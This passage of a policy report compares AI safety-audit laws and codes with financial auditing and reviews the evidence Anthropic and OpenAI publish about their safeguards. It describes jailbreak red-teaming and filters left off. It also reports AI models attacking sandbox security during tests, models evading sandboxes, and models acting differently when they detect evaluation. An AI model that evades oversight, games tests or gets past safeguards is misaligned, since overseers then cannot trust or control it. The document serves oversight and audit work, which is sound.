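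Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but generally has to explain what kind of material it removed and why. If the officials request access to the report, the act again provides for a version "with redactions". The act also exempts any unredacted report they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the audit clause gives them no clear right to it.

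The report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. If this description is not redacted, it will be the most useful part for an outside reader, because an auditor could report the same finding of substantial compliance after sampling 45 flagged accounts from the full year's log or after reviewing the framework and meeting the safety team.

Illinois SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign the report to certify the results, but it does not require any executive of the developer to sign anything about the developer's safeguards. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act as a move from transparency to verification. That describes the act's direction fairly, but the act largely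 lets the auditor decide how much to verify.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice whose safety and security chapter gives these companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

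A company that signs must write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally before putting the model on the market. The public may see only summaries. The AI Office receives fuller documents than Illinois law guarantees to the state's attorney general.

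At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the company assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The second part has to cover any failures to follow the framework since the last assessment, and the reasons for them. This is fairly close to recording deviations and looking for their causes, and it covers a period instead of a single day. But the code sets no sample size or method of selection, so a company could ask each department to report its own failures and, if none reported any, conclude that there had been none.

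The code also expects safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks, such as prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Attacking a safeguard before release is a strong test of its design, but it doesn't show that the safeguard ran every day afterwards. Outside evaluators must usually help evaluate a model, though much of their work concerns the model's capabilities.

Under the code, someone in the company must assure the board that its processes for managing risk are adequate, much as a head of internal audit would. The code does not require the chief executive to certify this each year. It guarantees level 2 evidence, because the company must at least examine its framework and look for lapses, but a company that did both properly would reach level 3.

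### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on how the companies should police their own AI development, the Associated Press reported. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, similar to the arrangement at a listed company.

Its wording is stronger than that of the state laws in one respect, because it refers to controls "operating as intended", which is the language of operating effectiveness. To say this honestly about its weapons filter, a company would need to know whether the filter had run throughout the period, whether anyone had switched it off, and how often it had missed a request it should have blocked. The framework document would not contain this information.

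The accord sets no testing method, no deadline and no penalty. A company could state that its controls were operating as intended based only on its head of safety's belief. Its external auditor might test a random sample of blocked and unblocked requests, or might read the policies and agree that they were sensible. Either would satisfy the accord, so it guarantees only level 1 evidence. A company that made a misleading public claim about its controls could still face action under other laws, including the state bans on false statements.

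### The FRONTIER Act

The strictest of these proposals is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to supervise frontier developers and set separate tiers for large and very large companies.

A large developer would have to publish a framework and commission a yearly compliance audit. Much of the audit clause matches Illinois's almost word for word, but two changes would make the audit stronger. The audit would cover compliance with the developer's own framework, so the auditor would clearly have to examine what the company did. The auditor would also have access to records, personnel and systems, in addition to materials. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write vague ones.

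A very large developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This organisation would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months on whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Each report would state the period covered, the methods used, any limits on access, and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". The person in charge would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, and sign the certification.

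The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. This is much closer to the outside examination of listed companies under section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley than anything in the state laws is. However, no chief executive would have to certify that the safeguards worked.

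A weakness of the bill is that it treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore find that a filter often fails and still call the company's safeguards acceptable because the model is useful enough. This standard doesn't test whether a control works, though it may be a reasonable way to decide whether to allow a model. The bill also doesn't define a material weakness, and it leaves the minimum amount of testing to later regulations. Its text alone guarantees level 2 evidence, and the regulations could raise this to level 4.

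If Congress passed the bill, a developer might be able to follow it instead of the Illinois act. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law also requires substantially equivalent independent audits. A federal law that required only transparency would not qualify, although Congress could still override the state's law directly.

### What a false statement costs

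The table gives the lowest level of evidence with which a developer could comply.

| Rule | What the developer must produce | How often | Who signs | Must anyone test operation? | Who sees the evidence | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework and model reports | Yearly review; a report for each new model | Nobody | No | Public; summaries of internal risk to the state | $1 million per violation | 1 |
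| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, in more detail | As in California | Nobody | No | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 |
| Illinois SB 315, audit from 2028 | Framework, model reports and outside audit | Yearly | Lead auditor | Not expressly | Auditor; redacted report to the state and public | $1 million, then $3 million | 2 |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework, model reports and self-assessment | At least every 12 months | No yearly certificate | Company must look for lapses; no method set | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | 2 |
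| White House accord | Internal controls with an external auditor | No deadline | Company leaders signed the accord itself | No method set | External auditor | None | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework, yearly audit and, for the largest companies, licensed verification | Yearly; at least every six months for verification | Auditor or verifier | Depends on regulations | Auditor or verifier; federal government; redacted reports to the public | $1 million per violation, counted daily | 2 |

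A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as a large developer under the state laws. The EU's maximum is far larger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by giving it misleading information in answer to a formal request. The FRONTIER Act would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so 30 days could cost $30 million. It would ban false statements in the reports that accompany new or substantially modified models only if the developer makes them knowingly. But a very large developer would also face penalties for any material misrepresentation or omission, knowing or not, in the report it sends the Under Secretary after each verifier's assessment.

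All three state laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had tested a random sample of its filter's decisions and missed a rare fault would have a strong defence. A developer that had tested nothing would have a weaker one, because a court might doubt that it was reasonable to claim that an untested safeguard worked. The three laws don't settle whether a developer needs evidence for such a claim, but New York's cybersecurity regulation requires evidence to support the certificate.

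The state laws also prohibit false statements but do not expressly require a developer to correct an old one. Failure to correct was the problem with the defence contractor MORSECORP's security score. A developer might publish an honest claim about a safeguard in January, discover in March that the safeguard had failed, and leave the claim on its website. A prosecutor could argue that leaving it there was misleading, or that the developer was no longer complying with its framework, but a clear duty to correct would be simpler to enforce.

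Under the three state laws, only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties for false statements. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations, and California also lets those staff sue a developer that breaks the whistleblower rules and recover attorney's fees if they win. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. None of the three laws offers employees a share of the penalty, unlike the False Claims Act, which did so for the whistleblower in the MORSECORP case. An employee who reports that a safeguard was never tested would be taking a considerable risk for no financial reward.

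## What comparable testing of AI safety controls would involve

The laws and codes for AI developers leave the method of testing almost entirely to the developer or its auditor. So a fair comparison with banks or federal agencies has to start with how well ordinary audit methods fit each of the developers' controls.

Developers' controls fall roughly into two groups. Organisational controls govern what people do and when. For example, a manager approves each release, the security team limits who can copy the model's weights (the files that hold the trained model), staff report incidents, and researchers evaluate a new model before colleagues start using it internally. Technical safeguards act on the model or on the traffic to and from it. Misuse classifiers are programs that read requests and answers and block harmful ones. Monitoring alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, and isolation stops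 a model in a test environment from reaching outside systems.

Some controls belong to both groups, such as a monitor that raises alerts automatically for a person to read.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the controls more finely, into governance, system and model levels. They expect audit findings about governance to stay valid longest, because companies seldom change who decides what. Findings about logging and access controls go out of date somewhat faster, though auditors can test these controls with skills they already have. Findings about classifiers go out of date fastest, and testing classifiers requires specialists, who are scarce.

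### What a capability evaluation leaves open

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts a model in a higher risk tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template lists the safeguards a model in that tier needs before release, including identity checks on users, monitoring and filters.

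A capability evaluation therefore shows which safeguards a developer needs, but not whether they work. Whether the model solves 10 per cent of the challenges or 80 per cent, the score doesn't measure how good the filter is. Testers often switch the safeguards off for these evaluations so that the filter doesn't hide what the model can do.

If the safeguards stay on during a test, a low score is ambiguous because the model may lack the ability, the filter may have blocked its answers, or the model may have held back. To attribute a low score to the filter, a tester has to compare results on the same tasks with and without it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a result describes one configuration of a system, including its settings, tools and safeguards, under one procedure (NTI, 2026). Changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can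 alter its score, and developers don't always report which setting they used.

The UK government's AI Security Institute treats safeguard testing as separate work. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute asks a developer to state what its safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and then decide whether all this is sufficient. The first step resembles an auditor defining what counts as a deviation. For example, a developer whose usage policy forbids cyberattacks would require its safeguards to prevent users from mounting them, and would ideally describe the attackers it has in mind. The principles don't cover protection against theft of the model's weights.

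A capability evaluation can be evidence about a control if the control is a requirement to run that evaluation. For example, if a framework requires an evaluation before internal use, a dated report shows that staff ran it, whatever the model scored.

### Eight releases and one late signature

Suppose a developer's framework requires the head of safety to approve every release in writing before users get access. The developer made eight releases last year, and an auditor wants to know whether the control operated.

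The auditor first needs a complete list of releases. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for cloud computing, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to build an inventory of models from the company's registries and compare it with training logs and deployment records. The reasoning is the same as for checking the list of leavers against payroll.

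The auditor also has to decide what counts as a release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, or roughly three a year, so a count of eight probably includes some smaller updates. If the framework also requires approval for a new version of the filter, or for offering the model on another company's cloud, the true count could be much higher.

With only eight releases, the auditor can inspect them all. Seven were approved before release, but the eighth approval is dated two days after users got access. The deviation rate for that year is one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. This rate is exact because the auditor inspected every release, so the auditor doesn't need to calculate an upper limit.

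The auditor then asks what happened. The head of safety may have agreed in a meeting and forgotten to sign, or the engineers may have released the model without asking. Both are deviations, because the framework required written approval beforehand, but the second is far more serious. The percentage is also a poor measure of severity, since a single unapproved release can expose every user to a dangerous model. If the eighth release was the developer's most capable model, the failure could well be a material weakness.

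The auditor should check that the head of safety not only signed on time but also had the evaluation and safeguard test results that day, and that those results met the framework's own thresholds. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that each sampled model went through adversarial testing, among other checks, before release.

The other organisational controls allow similar tests. For access to weights, the tester compares the accounts that can copy the files with the approvals for them and with the list of people who have left. For evaluation before internal use, the tester compares the date of the evaluation report with the date of the first internal request in the server logs. Incident reporting is harder to test because nobody has a complete list of incidents, but the tester can sample security alerts and support tickets and judge which ones staff should have reported.

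So an AI developer has no technical excuse for offering less than level 3 evidence on these controls. Good results on them would still not show that the technical safeguards work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had documented its risks and incident procedures but in 2017 left a known software flaw unpatched, which attackers exploited.

### A thousand harmful requests

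Suppose the same developer tests its misuse classifier on 1,000 harmful requests chosen at random, and the classifier blocks them all. The sampling formula used earlier for leavers' accounts gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. If users send ten million harmful requests, the result is consistent with up to 30,000 getting through. If the classifier had missed one of the 1,000, the limit would be about 0.47 per cent, or about 47,000 of the ten million.

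Even one complete answer about a biological weapon might be too many. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a miss. An expert who spent one minute checking each answer would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automated grader would be faster, but someone would have to test it too.

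A random sample of real harmful requests is also hard to get. The classifier's log of blocked requests is the easiest source, but it omits everything the classifier missed, just as the IT department's log omits leavers whom nobody reported. The developer could instead sample all the traffic, but if one request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100 million requests to find 1,000 harmful ones. In practice, experts write the test requests, so the 0.3 per cent applies only to requests like the ones they thought of.

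Tests should also report how often safeguards block harmless requests, since a classifier that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends this in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

### Where the sampling assumptions fail

Even three million tests without a miss would not show that a classifier can stop attackers, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. They look for whatever gets through and reuse it. A classifier might miss one request in a million on average and still miss nearly every request from a person who has found a gap, and that person can tell others. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer any request as if it had no safeguards.

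The formula for leavers' accounts relies on the assumption that failures in next month's departures will resemble those in last month's. This is reasonable when failures come from forgetfulness or staff shortages, but not when somebody is searching for them. Financial auditors face much the same difficulty with employees who collude to commit fraud.

Auditors rely on a single test of an automated control only while the control stays unchanged, but a classifier may change often. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to close newly discovered gaps. A single test would cover only one of that developer's 365 versions in a year. One model may also have different safeguards for different customers, which is why GovAI wants results for each major configuration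 instead of one result per model.

The model may behave differently when it detects a test, as staff may when an auditor is watching. Records of its ordinary use help reveal this, but they may contain no examples of the most dangerous situations, which are rare. Such changes in behaviour matter most for safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, and probably less for a separate filter that judges every request in the same way.

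In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues listed this as an assumption and defended it partly by arguing that language models did not then seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set thresholds that block further work. A developer that relies on the assumption today should therefore supply its own evidence for it.

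### Attack testing with stated effort

In red-teaming, skilled people search for gaps in the safeguards as attackers would, and try to get past them on the developer's behalf. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmark tests partly because red-teaming assesses existing safeguards against an opponent.

A red team's failure to break a safeguard means little unless the developer states how hard the team tried. METR's template would have a developer verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak for a model that could help non-experts build biological weapons. An outsider can at least check such a claim by asking for the testers' timesheets and qualifications.

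Clymer and colleagues describe a way to measure the effort needed to get around safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). A curve for each red-teamer then shows how the number of requests fulfilled grew with the hours spent. The developer pays red-teamers well for success and avoids giving them other incentives, such as shares in the company.

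The developer then estimates how much this delay reduces harm. With a attempts a year, damage D from each success, a probability p(t) that someone who spends time t succeeds, and a distribution f(t) of how long people are willing to spend, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards change p(t), the attacker's chance of success by time t, by making each stage take longer. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests, which would take 20 days without safeguards, and the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards adds 40 days. The attacker would then need 60 days to reach the same chance of success they would have had after 20. The developer also estimates the harm that would occur if it offered no model, and subtracts it to get the model's own contribution.

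Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers make 50 attempts a year, and that anyone who persists long enough to get all the answers has a 10 per cent chance of success. Getting all the answers takes 20 days without safeguards and 60 days with them. If 20 per cent of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 2 per cent for 60, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from one a year to one in ten years. If 10 per cent would persist for 60 days, the safeguards cut it only to one in two years. The red team did not measure what share of attackers would persist for 20 or 60 days. Those percentages come from the judgement of experts on such attacks, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

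Red-team testing also has limits. A red team of 50 people working 60 hours each provides 3,000 hours of testing, but 10,000 curious users spending 20 minutes each would exceed that in an evening. An hour of expert testing is worth more, but experts can't try everything a criminal might, because some approaches are illegal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) did not rank combinations of safeguards by effectiveness, because measuring their resilience to new kinds of attack was still an active area of research.

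A red-team result is useful evidence of how a particular version of a safeguard held up against a stated amount of effort. Nobody can convert it into a miss rate for all future attackers, and a developer that quotes it as one is claiming too much.

### Checking that the safeguard was switched on

A filter that resists 3,000 hours of attack before release gives no protection on a cloud service where nobody installed it, or when an engineer has switched it off.

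Ordinary methods work well for finding such gaps. The developer's servers can record every request and every classifier decision, so a tester can compare the two records. If they showed 10 million requests but only 9.8 million decisions, 200,000 requests would have bypassed the classifier. The comparison covers every logged request, so the tester doesn't need to sample, but still has to confirm that the request log is complete.

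To test monitoring, the tester can draw a random sample of alerts and check whether somebody reviewed each one by the deadline. The tester can also insert harmless imitations of bad behaviour to see whether they trigger alerts. Gomez and colleagues recommend testing whether logs capture the relevant activity and whether response teams can contain an incident. To test isolation, the tester can check change records to see whether the barriers stayed in place each day, and run attack tests to see whether they can contain a capable model.

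In *OpenAI's Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes having teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its research systems.

Such a test is only as demanding as the models used in it, so a barrier that contains this year's model may not contain the next one.

The wording of a control affects what counts as a failure. Suppose a classifier checks a request for weapons instructions and allows it. This is a deviation if the developer promised in its framework to block such requests, but a weakness in the design if it promised only to run every request through the classifier. Under the second wording, the developer can report a perfect record even if its classifier misses many harmful requests.

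### Retesting and continuous measurement

Because AI systems are updated frequently, their controls could be tested again after each update. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

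Reviewing safeguards this way is sound in principle but slow. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid, limited review takes six to eight weeks, and a safeguard updated daily would change about 50 times in that period. The developer could run a fixed set of automated tests after each small update and save the full review for large ones. Someone would have to decide which updates count as large, and the product team has an incentive to avoid full reviews.

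Continuous measurement avoids some of the delay. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release, and that the developer repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. They simulated a universal jailbreak that appeared suddenly and defeated the safeguards completely. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough.

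The three-month figure depends on the assumption that a novice needs weeks or months to do serious harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause a catastrophe within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Continuous testing also finds only what the testers look for. Testing by the developer's own staff is level 3 evidence, however often they do it.

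### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed.

The example by Clymer and colleagues starts from the claim that an AI assistant does not raise a certain risk above a set limit. Three claims support it: that the assistant could add to the risk in only one way, that the safeguards and the developer's policies keep this risk below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The second claim rests on smaller ones, such as the claim that the red team is more competent than the attackers it stands in for. A reviewer who doubts the red team's competence can see which conclusions depend on it. This is difficult with an ordinary safety report.

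The layout also shows where evidence is thin. Several of the smaller claims rest on "expert assessment" alone. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own policies and on the view that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. An auditor would regard those policies as level 1 evidence. Thin evidence is partly unavoidable before release, when there are no operating records, but after a few months the developer should cite those records instead of its policies.

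Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more broadly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI tend to treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems at release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the argument. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. New York's internal control certificates show that this can easily happen even when the questions on the form are good.

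OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, be allowed to continue without structured safety documentation. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines moved the safety argument earlier, into training, as Feakins and colleagues would want, but did not cover deployment.

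A safety case organises evidence but does not improve it. Its level on this reference's scale should be no higher than that of the weakest claim its conclusion depends on.

### A yardstick for developers

A fair yardstick asks for full control tests where these are possible and for a precise, limited claim where they are not.

| Control | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
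| Release approval | Whether each approval came before release | Whether the approver judged well |
| Access to weights | Whether each account had approval and closed on time | Whether a skilled thief could get in another way |
| Incident reporting | Whether staff reported known events on time | Events that nobody noticed |
| Evaluation before internal use | Whether the evaluation came first | Whether it found everything the model can do |
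| Misuse classifier | Whether it ran on all traffic, and how long stated testers took to defeat it | What a better or luckier attacker could do |
| Monitoring | Whether planted cases raised alerts and staff reviewed them | Behaviour unlike the planted cases |
| Isolation | Whether barriers stayed in place and held against the models tested | Whether they would hold a more capable model |

For a technical safeguard, a red-team exercise before release is level 2 evidence. Level 3 also requires attack tests on the versions in use during the period and records showing that the safeguard ran throughout it. Level 4 requires an independent party to do this work or repeat enough of it to reach its own conclusion. Brundage and colleagues' separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels grades how little an auditor has to rely on the company's word. They consider its top two levels infeasible at present,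 so even a level 4 test on this report's scale may leave an auditor unable to rule out deception by the developer.

Even with all these methods, testing can't put a reliable upper limit on what a determined attacker will find, and nobody can yet be sure that a model which recognises tests will behave the same way outside them. Developers therefore have reason to word their attestations narrowly, but they should still keep logs and state how many hours their red teams worked.

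There is also no agreed pass mark. GovAI finds no accepted way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. It also notes that current evaluations focus on the model and leave gaps in testing access controls and monitoring after release. Two developers could therefore each report 3,000 hours of red-teaming and a single jailbreak, and one could call its safeguards adequate while the other delayed release.

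## What evidence AI developers publish for their safety controls

Frontier developers publish evidence about their controls in several kinds of document besides their safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the company evaluated the model and which safeguards it added. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that each cover all its public models, and OpenAI has a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law.

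Many of the results in these documents come from capability evaluations, which don't show whether any safeguard works. Looking at the same three controls in each company's documents makes the evidence about them easier to compare. These controls are safeguards against misuse, protection of the model's weights, and approval of releases.

A developer that has published no test of a control may still have tested it. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both sides could be right, since the parliamentarians were objecting to the lack of published details and the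 company was defending its testing. The evidence levels below are based only on published evidence, so a company with a good but confidential testing programme may still be at level 1.

### Anthropic's filters against weapons requests

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy commits the company to maintaining or improving its protections against people with basic scientific training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers "at least as robust" as Constitutional Classifiers, the first ones Anthropic built for this purpose.

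Readers can judge this baseline because Anthropic published tests of those classifiers in early 2025. It invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 of them spent an estimated combined 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a lighter version and tried it on 10,000 machine-written attacks, of which 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent against the model without classifiers. It then opened a public demonstration, in which four people got through all eight levels within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

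The 3,000 hours of testing therefore apply to a version that was impractical to deploy. Together, the tests are good level 2 evidence, with a stated amount of effort and some unflattering results. Anthropic would have to run comparable attacks on today's classifiers to show that they are at least as robust.

Anthropic has also disclosed that its filters did not always run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that the company reported in its Risk Report of 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, generated some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could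 find the gap later without going back to the raw transcripts.

A tester could have found this by comparing the number of requests with the number of classifier decisions, provided the request count came from the platforms and not from the classifier's logs.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people had sent during those months. The screening flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

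Even with 30 clean transcripts, up to about 7 per cent of the 378, or roughly 27, could have problems, at 90 per cent confidence. This estimate uses the sampling method applied earlier to leavers' accounts, adjusted for a small population. The transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag are a bigger source of uncertainty, because The Next Web mentions no human check of them. Without one, the review depends on a model's judgement for almost all of the 133 million exchanges.

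This is level 3 evidence, because Anthropic examined whether the control had operated over a stated period and found that it had failed. The company considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

The disclosure also led Anthropic to revise an earlier attestation. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. It has since raised that rating to low.

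According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report has no chapter on hacking and gives it no formal rating because the policy does not cover this kind of misuse, although cyber incidents led to many of the report's changes.

Readers also have to check which product a result describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a test of those safeguards would provide no evidence about Mythos.

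### Anthropic's weights and release approvals

The published evidence on how developers protect model weights consists mostly of descriptions. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed the security controls it was planning and said many were already in place. The list included approval by more than one person for access to the weights, access that expired, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an appendix of about two pages on weight security, with an overview and a list of notable controls. Anthropic redacted the entire preceding appendix, including its title.

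A list of controls is level 1 evidence, however sensible the controls are. An auditor would want to know how many accounts could copy the model weights during the year and how many of those accounts had current approval, and publishing these numbers would not obviously help anyone steal the weights.

Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, when it amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders rather than only those compromised by a state. The current policy recommends that the whole industry protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, but Anthropic says it can't commit to doing this alone. Passing a test against the company's own standard would therefore be little evidence that its controls could stop a skilled employee.

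One incident in the August report involved access to models, but not to their weights. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without any blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, several weeks after the access path had opened. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes and found that nobody had taken any weights. The quick response is good evidence of how Anthropic handles incidents once it knows about them, but weak evidence of how well it detects them.

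Release approval is easier to test, and Anthropic describes it fairly precisely. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether it supports the company's deployment plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it.

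In the policy, Anthropic also commits to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. A reviewer who inspected dated approvals for every release could produce level 4 evidence. However, Anthropic does not promise in this clause to publish the results, and the review does not cover whether its decisions were good. Until results appear, the commitment is a level 1 statement.

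Anthropic has published one review of its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, after the policy's first year, it reported four shortfalls. In one, it completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In another, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

The late evaluation is what an auditor would call a deviation, and few organisations would volunteer it. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. This may well produce better evaluations, but organisations do not normally fix a missed deadline by extending it. The review counts as level 3 at best, because Anthropic did not explain how it had looked for shortfalls.

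Even a perfectly recorded approval depends on what the approver knows. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparison, stating that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This shortcut is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound.

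### OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical for cyber capability, so OpenAI had to show that its safeguards could stop both hostile users and the model itself from causing serious harm.

The main figure on misuse comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks. This was a large improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59 per cent. But OpenAI did not give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate how precise the figure is.

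The 8.5 per cent also doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed. It comes from testing the model's trained refusals against jailbreaks, which are harder to refuse than ordinary harmful requests. OpenAI adds separate classifiers and offline detection, which might catch some of the requests that the model fails to refuse, but attackers will reuse whatever works. This is level 2 evidence because the developer ran the test before release.

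OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing but doesn't name the outside testers or state how long they worked. It refers readers to the system card for more detail. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to that card, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. Publishing such corrections is good practice, and this one also shows that a company can get its own test wrong.

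In one alignment test, OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. If there were 20, Astra's result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 11 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. If there were 500, the limit would be 0.5 per cent. The test ran without active cyber safeguards, so it measured the model's behaviour and not the controls around it.

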